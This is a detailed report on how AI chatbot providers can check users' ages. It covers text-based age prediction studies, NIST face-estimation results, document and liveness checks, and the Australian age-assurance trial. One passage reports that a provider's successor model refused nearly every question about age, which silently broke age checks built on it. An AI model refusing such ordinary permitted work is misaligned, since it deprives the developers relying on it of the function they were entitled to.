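Google gave the fullest description of its method for YouTube, announcing in July 2025 that it would infer age from the videos a user searches for, the categories they watch and the age of the account. Biometric Update considered OpenAI's system the same type, and noted that both companies gain a growing store of behavioural data from this approach.

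Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. The suspension would also cover people who say they are adults but whom Meta's age-prediction technology flags as likely teenagers.

None of the four companies gave an error rate in these announcements. Without one, a parent or regulator can compare what the companies forbid but can't tell which is best at detecting children.

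### Guessing age from words

Academic experiments are the next best evidence, because they report their samples and error rates. They don't test the companies' systems, and in most of them the model predicts age from text alone, without account ages or hours of use.

The best result so far is for conversations in Chinese. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 8,328 artificial conversations, some from anonymised requests for emotional support and others from the topics of school textbooks and adult examinations. They chose adults who would be hard to tell from minors, such as university students with worries like a teenager's. No one in the 1,665 test conversations stated an age or school stage outright.

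Their system gives a language model a set of rules for weighing evidence. The model has to quote the words behind each conclusion and check that they describe the speaker's current situation, since a parent may mention a child's exam and an adult may reminisce about school. The system flagged 90% of the minors, and 94% of the people it flagged were minors. With a plain prompt, the same model flagged 88% of the minors, and 83% of the people it flagged were minors, so the rules mainly reduced the number of adults wrongly flagged.

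Those figures correspond to missing about 10% of minors and wrongly flagging about 6% of adults. But half the people in the test were minors. On a service where 10% of users are minors, the same error rates would mean that only about 62% of flagged users were minors.

The system also classifies a conversation as an adult's when there is too little evidence of the user's age. That suits a benchmark with two labels, but a service that did the same would treat children as adults whenever their conversations didn't reveal their age, for example if they talked only about football. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a deployed system could ask for clarification or apply a more cautious policy.

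Fifty adults in their twenties also judged 40 of the conversations. They were right 73% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time on the items written to be near the boundary, which is little better than chance. There were only five of those items, but the result makes sense, because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old can be in the same class and write about the same exam in indistinguishable ways.

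The larger concern is that a language model wrote the conversations to fit a given life stage. They therefore contain the clues that a language model associates with being young, and real teenagers' conversations may contain fewer of them.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested whether six language models could infer people's ages from their writing. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand in a biology exam. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and hedged, while the 45-year-old wrote about ice hockey tickets. Lee asked the models to match each answer to a writer, described by age and sex. In a separate test, the models estimated the age without any options, and Lee counted an estimate as correct if it was within three years.

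| Model | 17-year-old's answer assigned to an adult | 17-year-old's age estimated within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 0% |

Random matching would assign the answer to an adult 67% of the time, so three of the models did worse than chance. They treated careful prose as a sign of maturity. Even the better models mostly failed without options to choose from, although the scoring counted an estimate of 20 as correct for a minor.

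Lee's case study uses three texts, chosen because the teenager sounds old, and a chatbot company can usually judge a user's age from far more than one paragraph. The study doesn't measure how common such teenagers are. But they are the ones a text-based system will miss, and a chatbot's heavier teenage users may well include many of them.

Lee also found that, for five of the six models, stated confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with being right. A developer who scores users by asking a language model how sure it is that they are minors, then sets a threshold on the answer, might be sorting them by a number that carries no information. The score has to be based on tests against known ages.

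Predicting age from real chat histories is even harder. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, with their ages from a survey. They removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then asked an open-weight model, Llama 3.3, to put each person in one of four age brackets. The model chose the correct bracket for about half of them. It correctly classified 69% of the 18- to 24-year-olds but none of the 59 people aged 45 or over, partly because it treated an interest in current technology as a sign of youth.

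A company with the full messages would do better, though perhaps not much better. People rarely tell a chatbot their age, and only about one message in 200 in Zaman and Garimella's data disclosed one. Among users whose age the model eventually predicted correctly, its guess became right and stayed right at a median of 70% of the way through their history, compared with 5% for gender and country.

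How well age prediction works across languages is mostly unknown. Zhang and colleagues left the question for future work, and Lee's texts are all in English. Zaman and Garimella's donors come from four countries but are all adults, so their data can't show how often such a method would miss a Brazilian or a Nigerian teenager. The model in their study correctly guessed the country of 95% of Indian users but only 53% of Pakistanis, often treating fluent English as a sign that someone was American or British. A model could easily make similarly narrow assumptions about how a 15-year-old writes, so its accuracy at predicting age may also differ by country.

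Younger children often talk to a chatbot instead of typing, so a model can also estimate their age from their voice. This report's definitions class that as age estimation, but the software is the same kind of language model. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that accept audio on recordings of children under 13. Depending on the model and the test, between 2.5% and 42.5% of the answers put the speaker above 13. Every model that gave an answer classified some children aged 5 to 11 as adults.

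The models sometimes classified the speaker in the same recording as under 13 one time and over 18 another. During the research, a provider replaced one model with a successor that refused nearly every question about age. A company that had built its age check on the older model would have lost the check without any change to its own code. Stewart and colleagues concluded that claims about child safety should rest on tests of the whole pipeline, because testing the model alone would miss failures like this.

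### Why true ages are scarce

All of these systems need accounts with known ages for training and testing. Minors who lie about their age appear in the records as adults. Those who tell the truth are given the teenage version, which behaves differently, and they presumably behave differently when using it.

Identity checks can give a company millions of confirmed adults but very few confirmed minors who had pretended to be older. The people who complete a check after being flagged are mainly adults who want their access back, and a 15-year-old who has claimed to be 20 has no reason to send in a passport. Collecting verified ages from children under 13 also runs into parental consent rules.

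Researchers have the same difficulty. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studies teenagers who rely too heavily on companion chatbots. To find Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, look for clues such as school schedules and parental control. They call the result a screening label, not verified demographic information. This is a sensible way to gather posts for reading, but using the labeled posts to test age prediction would be circular, because another language model would score well by making the same assumptions.

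Testing an age-prediction model against self-declared ages gives a misleading measure of how many minors it misses. Suppose a service has 90,000 users under 18, of whom 60,000 declared their real age and 30,000 claimed to be adults. Suppose also that the model recognises 90% of the first group from their behaviour but only half of the second, who are older on average and take more care to seem adult. A test on declared ages would count only the first group as minors, giving a miss rate of 10%. But those 60,000 were already in the teenage version, so the prediction made no difference to them. The model is needed only for the other 30,000, and it misses 15,000 of them.

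The measured rate of wrongly restricted adults is also inaccurate. Each time the model correctly flags one of the 30,000 minors, the test counts a wrongly restricted adult, because the account gives an age of 20. An engineer who tunes the system to reduce that number will train it to accept false ages.

Grading an age-prediction model against users' stated ages is a worse test if the model also uses stated age as a signal, as ChatGPT's system does. Such a model could score perfectly by copying the stated age. Nothing public shows that OpenAI tested its system this way. But the reported 12% could mean very different things depending on whether the minors in the test had declared their age or hidden it, and no one has said which they did.

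Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting people whose ages have been independently checked and looking at the accounts they really use. Zaman and Garimella's donors show that people will hand over complete chat histories for research if asked and paid. A similar study of teenagers, with their parents' consent, could include those who had signed up as adults. It would measure the right group, though it would still miss the families who refuse.

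### What the Australian trial found

The Australian government-funded trial was well placed to run such a test but did not. Its volume on age inference, from the Age Check Certification Scheme, covers nine providers and opens with the finding that inference "can be done in Australia" and is effective in a variety of uses. The evaluation was a desk review in which staff relied on interviews and vendors' documents, did no hands-on testing, and used "accuracy (as claimed)" as one of their criteria. Because the finding of effectiveness is based on vendors' descriptions of their products, it is much weaker than the trial's results for verification, where people used the systems.

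The review is more useful for judging which signals to trust. A match with the electoral roll is strong evidence, since Australians must be 18 to vote. Enrolment in a particular school year is also strong evidence, but Year 9 and 10 pupils are typically between 14 and 16, so it isn't precise enough for a limit of 16. The Age Check Certification Scheme placed patterns of account activity among the weaker signals, and it treated general browsing behaviour with caution. Vendors typically combined the weaker signals or used them for early screening. Most of the signals OpenAI has disclosed belong in this weaker group.

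Even strong signals of age need careful interpretation. Holding a credit card, for example, doesn't prove that someone is 18. The Scheme described it as implying adulthood, but noted elsewhere in the same volume that Australians can be additional cardholders from 16.

Near the age limit, the vendors' systems had the same difficulty as the human readers of Chinese dialogues. Verifymy infers age from email addresses and login patterns, and its results for people aged 16 to 19 often clustered close to the threshold of 18. Its clients typically discarded those results and asked for a face scan. Others set a buffer, for example by ignoring any inferred age between 17.5 and 18.5. Used this way, inference mostly spares obvious adults a further check, and 17-year-olds need another method.

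Inference is also better at recognising adults than children, and more data won't remove this difference. Adults leave records when they vote, borrow money, buy alcohol or keep an email address for twenty years. The Age Check Certification Scheme observed that children are unlikely to have a large enough digital footprint for inference to work on them, except through their school. A lack of records is weak evidence that someone is a child, because recent migrants don't have many either.

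On the first day of a new account, a chatbot company has only a stated age, an email address, a device and perhaps a few messages. If it treats a declared adult as an adult until the predicted age changes, a child who lied has the full adult product until then. Fowler argued that OpenAI should either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger checks before giving access. The company could also start every new account in the teenage version and unlock the rest once there is evidence of adulthood. That would protect children from their first message onward, but new adults would face the restrictions for days or weeks unless they proved their age. Without some such rule, a teenager whom the system catches can open another account with the same false birth date, and the prediction has to start again from nothing.

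## Estimating age from a face

A face scan gives a company evidence of a new user's age before the user has typed anything, so it can help on an account's first day, when age inference has little data. Adults whom ChatGPT's prediction system has wrongly restricted can also use a face scan to get the restrictions lifted. Age estimation needs only one photo, which the company can delete as soon as the software returns an age, whereas face recognition compares two photos to check whether they show the same person.

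### From a photo to a decision

The software finds the face in the image and passes it to a neural network, which converts the pixels into an estimated age, such as 22.4. Developers train the network on photos of people whose ages they know, adjusting it to bring its estimates as close as possible to the true ages. Nobody specifies which features it should use, so it may rely on skin texture, bone structure or anything else in the picture that changes with age.

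The service then compares the estimated age with a pass mark, such as a challenge age of 25. Small differences in this rule can change how many minors pass. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's regularly updated report on its test of these systems, found that the French vendor Unissey's yes-or-no function accepted only estimates above 25, while NIST's rule also accepts 25. Unissey's model returns whole years, so its challenge age was in effect 26. The extra year cut the share of 14- to 17-year-old boys who passed from 10.7% to 6.1%.

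A developer could also train a network to predict whether a person is over 18 without first estimating their age. Hanaoka and colleagues invited vendors to submit such classifiers and have so far found no evidence that they do better than age estimators.

Vendors often quote the mean absolute error, which is the average gap in years between estimated and true age, ignoring direction. It is a poor guide to a yes-or-no decision, because minors pass when their ages are greatly overestimated, and an average gives little information about how often that happens. Suppose two models are tested on 17-year-olds with a challenge age of 25. The first estimates everyone's age as 20, so its mean absolute error is three years and it passes nobody. The second is right for 80% of them and estimates the other 20% as 27. Its mean absolute error is two years, but it passes 20% of the minors.

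Real algorithms differ in the same way. On photos of 14- to 17-year-old boys from immigration offices, Unissey's algorithm had a mean absolute error of 3.4 years, slightly better than the 3.6 years for the American firm ROC's algorithm. But at a challenge age of 25, Unissey's passed 10.7% of the boys, while ROC's passed 1.3%. In *FATE*, a slide presentation on the test, Hanaoka (2025) described mean absolute error as a generic indicator and noted that errors can be lopsided.

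### How NIST tests the algorithms

NIST first tested age estimation in 2014 and reopened the test in September 2023. Developers send in compiled software, and NIST runs it on its own machines against private photos, so developers can't tune their software to them. By late August 2025 the results covered 33 algorithms from 20 developers.

The photos come from US government files, about 11.5 million of them in four sets.

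| Photo set | Photos | Origin | Main use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | US consulates in Mexico | Repeating the 2014 test, and measuring error on children |
| Border | 2.7 million | Webcams that officers point at travellers entering the US | Effect of poor image quality |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | US police, after arrest | Accuracy on standardised photos |
| Immigration office | 1.1 million | Interviews at US immigration offices | Challenge ages and differences by region of birth |

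No vendor's own test can match these large, independent samples of people whose birth dates officials had recorded. But Hanaoka and colleagues describe several limits of the test. The algorithms are prototypes and may differ from the products on sale. NIST ran them on stored photos, not in live sessions where a person could pose again. It did not measure the effect of disguises, cosmetics or attempts to fool the software, and it did not recommend a pass mark.

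The algorithms have improved since 2014. On the same visa photos that NIST used that year, the best mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years to 3.1 in the first report of May 2024, and to 2.6 by August 2025 with an algorithm from the vendor Regula. But even the most improved algorithm gave a better estimate than the 2014 leader on only about two thirds of individual photos, which Hanaoka and colleagues took as a sign of some randomness in the estimates.

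### Choosing a challenge age

For a legal limit of 18, the pass mark is conventionally set seven years higher, at a "challenge age" of 25. Hanaoka and colleagues published the results for each year of age, using the immigration-office photos.

At 25, the share of 17-year-olds who passed ranged from 1.9% for the best algorithm to 52% for the worst, with a median of about 8%. Raising the challenge age to 28 reduced the range to between 0.5% and 26%. Younger children were much less likely to pass. The range for 14-year-olds was 0.1% to 25% at a challenge age of 25, and from almost none to 10% at 28. (All these rates give equal weight to both sexes and to six regions of birth, and some of those groups have much higher rates than the average.)

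The table shows five of the 33 algorithms, including the best, the worst and the middle one (Ondato's) for 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25. The last two columns give the share of adults who would have to go through another check.

| Algorithm | 17-year-olds passed at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 28 | 14-year-olds passed at 25 | 14-year-olds passed at 28 | Adults needing another check at 25 | Adults needing another check at 28 |
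|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Regula (000) | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| ROC (001) | 6.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 15.1% |
| Ondato (001) | 7.8% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 10.3% | 17.7% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (001) | 52.2% | 26.3% | 24.6% | 10.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

Suppose a service has 100,000 users under 18, spread evenly over the ages 14 to 17, and all of them take the face check at a challenge age of 25. Idemia's algorithm would pass about 800 of them, Ondato's about 4,200 and Hangzhuo AIlu's nearly 39,000. If the service used Ondato's algorithm and raised the challenge age to 28, it would pass about 900, close to Idemia's result at 25. However, it would send 17.7% of adults to another check, compared with 14.0% for Idemia's algorithm at 25. A service can therefore partly make up for a weaker algorithm by raising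 the challenge age, but more adults will have to take another check.

The figures for adults look low because NIST averaged them over ages 18 to 71, weighting each year equally. Seven of those 54 one-year groups (ages 18 to 24), or 13%, fall below a challenge age of 25, and Idemia's figure is only slightly higher, at 14.0%. An adult's chance of needing another check therefore depends mostly on whether they are younger than the challenge age, and much less on the quality of the algorithm.

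With the threshold set at 25, Idemia's algorithm passed only 3% of 18-year-olds, 6% of 19-year-olds and 10% of 20-year-olds, so at least nine in ten people at each of these ages would have to prove their age another way. A chatbot's adult users are probably younger on average than NIST's even spread of ages. If 40% of them were under 25, perhaps a third of all adult users would need a second check. A company that expects a face check to handle most of its users could find that it mainly needs a good document check.

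Hanaoka and colleagues rejected the argument that people just over the age limit should expect some inconvenience, and that their difficulties should therefore count for less. They reasoned that a challenge age exists only to make up for imperfect technology.

Comparing algorithms at a fixed challenge age can also exaggerate the differences between them. An algorithm that tends to underestimate ages will pass fewer minors at 25, but it will also send more adults to another check. Passing only about 1% of 17-year-olds requires a challenge age of 26 for Regula's algorithm and 28 for ROC's. At those settings, both would send roughly 15% of adults to another check (Regula's figure is interpolated from its rates at 25 and 28), even though Regula's seems nearly three times as good at stopping 17-year-olds when both are set to 25. A buyer should compare algorithms at the same rate of missed minors,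 then look at how many adults each sends to another check.

One of NIST's summary figures, a single rate of missed minors, is misleading. Hanaoka and colleagues meant to weight each age by how likely minors of that age are to try to get past the check, and they assumed for illustration that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only about 1% of 13-year-olds. Their printed formula instead gives younger children the most weight. The published results match that formula when it is applied to ages 14 to 17, with about 64% of the weight on 14-year-olds and 3% on 17-year-olds. At a challenge age of 25, this gives Idemia's algorithm a rate of 0.3%, while reversing the weights as intended gives about 1.5%. The rates for each year of age don't have this problem, so a developer should use those.

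### The rankings in 2026

NIST's public results page ranks algorithms by their challenge-25 rate on the immigration-office photos. Its early figures match the report's rates for 17-year-olds, so the leaders can be tracked over time. In May 2024, Incode's algorithm had the lowest rate of the first six, at 4.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. By October 2024, Idemia led with 2.4%, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*, and its next version reached 1.9% in 2025. Dermalog ranked first in NIST's update of 15 May 2026, with 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

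The record roughly halved in the first five months and has moved little since. Dermalog's 1.7% has a margin of error of one percentage point, so it can't be reliably distinguished from Idemia's 1.9%. The leading algorithms may be approaching the limit of what a single photo can reveal about a 17-year-old's age, though two years of results are too few to be sure.

Individual vendors can still improve a great deal. Dermalog's two algorithms in the August 2025 results passed 13% and 15% of 17-year-olds. The 15% came from the newer one, submitted in January 2025. The Dermalog algorithm that led in May 2026 passed about a ninth as many. A service still using the January 2025 version would be running a much worse check than Dermalog's current ranking suggests, so anyone auditing a face check needs to know the exact version in use as well as the vendor.

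Which algorithm ranks first also depends on the measure. ROC (2026) advertises that its February 2026 algorithm ranked first for average error on mugshots and in NIST's category for child online safety, which covers ages 13 to 16. In the May update, an algorithm that Entrust submitted under the Onfido name had the lowest false negative rate for women so far, 6.0%. Biometric Update did not report how many minors the same algorithm passed, so the 6.0% alone doesn't show that it is the better check. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, September 2026) notes that the ranking changes with the weight given to each age, the people in the photos, the image resolution and the pass mark. NIST had similarly found that none of the first six algorithms it tested clearly outperformed the others.

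### Why limits of 13 and 16 are harder

Average error is smaller for children than for adults. Hanaoka and colleagues tested algorithms on the Mexican visa photos of people from birth to 17. The best algorithm's estimates for babies under one were off by about four months on average, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Babies change quickly and in much the same way, but teenagers reach puberty at different ages, so two 14-year-olds can look several years apart.

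In the first results, from May 2024, the mean absolute error for ages 13 to 16 ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reported that by October 2024 the best figure was 1.9 years, from the British firm Yoti. That is a large error for an age band four years wide. Yoti's algorithm had a true positive rate of 57% for 13- to 16-year-olds, which appears to mean that it placed 57% of them in the right band. Its false positive rate for 8- to 12-year-olds was 8.3%. For a service that wants to admit teenagers and keep out younger children, that is a poor result from a leading algorithm.

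The Australian trial produced similar errors with live products. The Age Check Certification Scheme ran about 28,000 face tests on systems from 13 vendors (it gives two totals, 27,457 and 28,514). The best systems had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, which is too imprecise to enforce Australia's limit of 16, at least without a buffer.

Suppose that a model's age estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with a mean absolute error of 1.4 years. The standard deviation is then about 1.75 years (the mean absolute error divided by about 0.8). If a service admits anyone whose estimated age is at least 16, a child who has just turned 15 gets in 28% of the time. To keep that below 5%, the service has to raise the threshold to about 18, which rejects around 80% of people aged sixteen and a half, although they are old enough.

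NIST's tests on photos suggest that an even wider buffer is needed, probably because real errors are larger and more lopsided than this bell curve implies. In results up to August 2025, the strictest algorithm needed a challenge age of 20 to pass no more than 5% of 15-year-olds, and 23 to pass no more than 1%. At either challenge age, most 16- and 17-year-olds would have to prove their age another way.

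A lower limit is harder to enforce mainly because people in the buffer are less likely to have proof of age. With a limit of 18, they are young adults, most of whom can find some document that proves their age. With a limit of 16, they are teenagers, who often have no driving licence or passport, and with a limit of 13 even fewer have one. The immigration-office photos don't include anyone under 14, so they can't be used to estimate how large the buffer for a limit of 13 would have to be.

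The Age Check Certification Scheme also reported that, for an age limit of 18, most systems had a true positive rate of at least 92% when the estimated age was 19 or more. This could mean that at least 92% of adults received an estimate of 19 or more, which would give no information about minors. Or it could mean that at least 92% of the people with such an estimate were adults. In that case, up to 8% of those who passed were minors, and the figure would depend on how many minors took the test. Neither reading gives the share of 17-year-olds who passed, which a service would need to know.

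### Poor photos, glasses and the same face twice

The border photos show how much accuracy depends on the picture. Officers take them quickly with a webcam, so travellers often have their heads turned, and a bright background can leave the face dark. The eyes are about 38 pixels apart on average, compared with 69 in the visa photos, according to NIST's (2026) report card for one of the algorithms.

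Some algorithms lose far more accuracy than others on such photos. With a challenge age of 25, Cognitec's algorithm passed 0.5% of 14- to 17-year-old boys on the immigration-office photos and 5.1% on the border photos. Yoti's latest entry in the August 2025 results went from 0.8% to 7.7%, and Jumio's from 2.1% to 22.9%. Idemia's went only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Cognitec's and Idemia's algorithms were nearly level on good photos, yet Cognitec's passed ten times as many boys on bad ones. (A few weak algorithms, including Neurotechnology's, did slightly better on the bad photos.)

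Glasses also affect the estimate. Four of the first six algorithms made larger errors on people wearing them, sometimes guessing too old and sometimes too young. Hanaoka and colleagues also ran the algorithms on each frame of a one-minute phone video of one of the NIST researchers. The estimates varied even while he kept still, and varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned. They tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. He is an adult, so the video can't show how many years glasses would add to a 16-year-old's estimated age, but a teenager could easily try wearing them to seem older.

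The best evidence on how much age estimates vary between photos of one person comes from the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000 in nearly the same pose. NIST tested algorithms on 1,991 of these photos. Estimates for consecutive days differed by one to three years on average, depending on the algorithm, although little had changed except his hair, his clothes and the light.

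The first six algorithms also consistently overestimated Kalina's age, by around five years, and Hanaoka and colleagues don't know why. A consistent overestimate lets the same teenager through every time, however few attempts the service allows. A young-looking adult whose age is consistently underestimated will keep failing. Day-to-day variation instead gives a minor just below the pass mark another chance with each new photo, so a service that allows unlimited retries will let through more minors than its single-photo error rate implies.

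An earlier photo can correct part of the consistent error. NIST tested a function that takes a second picture of the same person, along with that person's age at the time. If the algorithm overestimated the age in the old photo, it can lower its estimate for the new one. According to Hanaoka's slides, this cut the mean absolute error of Idemia's algorithm from 3.0 to 2.0 years and that of Neurotechnology's from 5.5 to 3.6. But a service could use this function only if it had kept a photo of the user with a proven age, and in that case it could usually calculate the user's current age without an estimate.

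### From laboratory photos to phone selfies

None of NIST's photo sets closely resembles what a chatbot company would receive. Officials took all the photos, usually of people who had no reason to try to look older. A 16-year-old with a phone can choose the lighting, angle and make-up, and can see whether the first attempt worked.

Robin Tombs, the chief executive of Yoti, argued that the mugshots, many of them 480 by 600 pixels, are the NIST images closest to phone selfies. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* quoted his figures for a later Yoti algorithm, which had a mean absolute error of 1.71 years on mugshots of white men aged 18 to 30. He has a point about resolution, but the mugshots can't show how often a 15-year-old's selfie would pass, because nobody in the set is under 17, NIST knows only each person's year of birth,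 and police take mugshots with standard equipment and lighting.

A company may also deploy a different model from the one NIST tested. Idemia's best algorithm in the August 2025 results takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, which is a lot for a phone app. Two vendors in the Australian trial ran their models on the user's device, which is better for privacy but probably requires a smaller, possibly less accurate model. Persona was among the face-estimation vendors in the Australian trial but not among the developers in NIST's results to August 2025, though it may use another firm's model. Persona also lets clients set their own thresholds and buffers, so two companies using it could miss very different numbers of minors.

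A live check could also do better than NIST's figures. An app can prompt users to take off their glasses or move to better light, and it can reject a blurred picture, whereas NIST's algorithms returned an estimate for almost every photo, good or bad. An app can also average several frames, which should smooth out some of the variation seen across Kalina's pictures. NIST planned to study whether video improves accuracy. None of this would correct an algorithm that consistently overestimates a particular person's age.

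A company can test its own age check by recruiting people whose ages it has confirmed and having them take the check on their own phones, with the same version and settings its users get. Hanaoka and colleagues recommend that such a test include realistic numbers of boys and girls at each year of age. An algorithm that does well on a group of mostly 14-year-olds can do badly on 17-year-olds, who are the minors most likely to pass the check.

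## Checking documents, bank records and device age signals

A face check with a challenge age of 25 sends most adults in their early twenties to a second check, usually of an identity document. A document gives an exact birth date, so it can separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, which a face scan can't do reliably. But a document check has more steps, each of which can go wrong.

### From a photographed licence to a yes or no

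Suppose a 22-year-old photographs her driving licence for the firm that checks ages for a chatbot company. If the photo has glare, blur or a missing corner, the software may reject the licence, even though it is genuine, before checking any of its details.

The software then tests whether the licence is authentic. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, distinguishes tampering (altering a genuine document) from counterfeiting (making a false one) in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026). It also defines "document liveness" as the presence of the original physical document, so a photo of a licence on a screen would fail. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C Age Verification* (2025), from the Australian trial, software usually looks for holograms and watermarks, compares the layout with known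 templates, and searches the image for signs of editing. The software can accept a good fake or reject a worn but genuine licence.

Next, the software reads the birth date by optical character recognition, which turns a picture of text into characters. A misread digit can make the software record a minor as an adult. Some systems avoid this by reading the date from a passport's chip over the phone's short-range radio. Even if the date is right, the document may belong to someone else, and only some systems in the Australian trial could check whether it had been reported lost or stolen.

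The user then takes a selfie, and liveness detection software tries to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. Active versions require the user to blink or turn her head, while passive versions only analyse the picture. Either kind can accept a video of someone else or reject a real person in a dim room. If the selfie passes, another program compares it with the portrait on the licence. This program can reject the licence's owner if the portrait is eight years old, or accept somebody who resembles her.

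Finally, the checking firm sends the developer an answer, typically just "over 18: yes". If the developer has set the wrong age limit, this answer can be wrong even when every earlier step was right. The Age Check Certification Scheme named misconfigured age limits as a risk and found that some vendors gave their clients too little guidance on settings.

### What American tests found

The US Department of Homeland Security tested three of these steps separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Authenticity testing had the worst results. The department tested seven document checkers on genuine Maryland and California cards and on fakes supplied through its investigators' laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five exceeded the department's limit for accepting fakes, four exceeded its limit for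 rejecting genuine cards, and only one stayed within both limits.

One system rejected over 97% of the genuine licences but accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so fakes were at least three times as likely as genuine licences to be accepted. Another rejected only 0.6% of genuine licences but accepted 13.8% of fakes, so a developer that knew only the first figure would overestimate how well the system worked.

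Systems did better at matching selfies to documents. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers tried 16 systems on three phone models. Ten systems met all the thresholds, but three wrongly rejected more than half of the genuine matches, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some systems failed at an earlier step, cropping the portrait out of the document.

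The department also compared selfies with documents belonging to people of similar demographics. On the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common as with randomly chosen impostors, and only seven of the 16 systems kept them to an acceptable level. This comparison is more relevant to age checks, because a teenager who borrows a licence will probably borrow it from a brother, sister or friend. Siblings may well be even harder to tell apart, but neither outlet gives a figure for them.

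Liveness detection fell in between. Only one of 12 passive systems met the threshold for missed attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The department did not name the vendors, but several have published or claimed their own results. The table includes figures from Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, which appear to be for the one document checker that met both thresholds.

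| Step | Vendor | Genuine documents or users refused | Fakes or impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document authenticity | Microblink | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| Selfie match | Paravision | under 0.08% | under 0.01% |
| Passive liveness | Paravision | under 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Active liveness | Idemia | 4.8% | 3.3% |

If a company required users to pass all of the first three checks and the checks' errors were independent, it would refuse just under 4% of genuine users. This estimate is close to the best case because it is based on leading vendors and leaves out every other cause of failure, such as bad photos.

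Tests of complete checks in people's homes have found much higher refusal rates. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues had 3,991 American adults photograph their identity cards and faces with their own phones, using five commercial products. The products wrongly rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of them. At the lowest of these rates, a chatbot company that checked 300,000 adults would wrongly turn away about 31,500.

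The study's data are from August 2023 to April 2024, so current products may do better. But Fatima and colleagues left out participants who gave up partway through, some for technical reasons, which probably makes the products look better than they were. The study tested only genuine users, so its results don't show how many minors the products would miss.

### The Australian results

The Australian trial's error rates are far lower, at 2.95% for missed minors and 3.07% for wrongly restricted adults. They come from a mystery-shopper exercise in which 328 people tried to get past the age checks of a sample of vendors.

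It isn't clear which systems these rates describe. The Age Check Certification Scheme presents them in one place as the results of the whole exercise and in another as those of the "best-performing systems", which would be a much weaker finding. The volume also puts both rates below 3% and gives an overall accuracy of 97.05%, which is 100% minus the 2.95%. Given the two error rates, that accuracy could be right only if everyone tested was under age. The arithmetic mistake changes the accuracy by little more than a tenth of a point, but the uncertainty about which systems were counted is serious.

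Individual products could be much worse than 3%. When the age limit was 18, Verifymy's product refused up to half of 18- and 19-year-olds and 17% of people aged 25 or over. A birth date proves that someone is 18 as clearly as it proves that someone is 40, so a pure record check shouldn't be less accurate near the limit. Verifymy's product was probably estimating some users' ages, or searching records that young adults don't have yet.

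Some of the samples were also very small. The Scheme described DigiChek's system as effective after it completed 11 tests correctly. A system that failed one time in five would still pass all 11 tests about 9% of the time.

The Scheme also concluded that even AI-generated forgeries were "unlikely to pose a threat to computer-based analysis", but it gave no rate of accepted fakes to support this. The American test's results deserve more weight because it did count accepted fakes. Most of the systems it tested failed, though it covered cards from only two states.

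### Records that someone else holds

A user doesn't have to photograph a document if another organisation already knows her age. Australia's ConnectID sends her to her bank's app, where she logs in and agrees to share that she is over 18. The bank confirms this from the birth date it checked when she opened the account, and ConnectID never sees her details. A 15-year-old with his own account gets a "no". If he uses a parent's tablet, he still has to get past the bank's login, which parents probably guard better than a streaming password.

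Other services compare details that the user types in with credit files, electoral rolls or mobile-operator records. AgeChecked, a vendor in the Australian trial, starts with these checks and moves to a face scan or a document if they fail. A match shows that an adult with those details exists, but a child may have typed them, since most children know their parents' names, address and birthdays. A mobile contract is even weaker evidence, because a parent may hold the contract for a child's phone.

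Government digital identity checks take two forms. In one, a service sends a licence number and name to a government database, which reports whether they match. This has the same weakness as a credit-file match, since anyone holding the licence can copy the number. In the other, the licensing authority puts a digitally signed licence on the owner's phone, and the owner agrees to release an "over 18" claim from it. Someone borrowing the phone would also have to unlock it and approve the request. The Age Check Certification Scheme reports that this form is live in Queensland.

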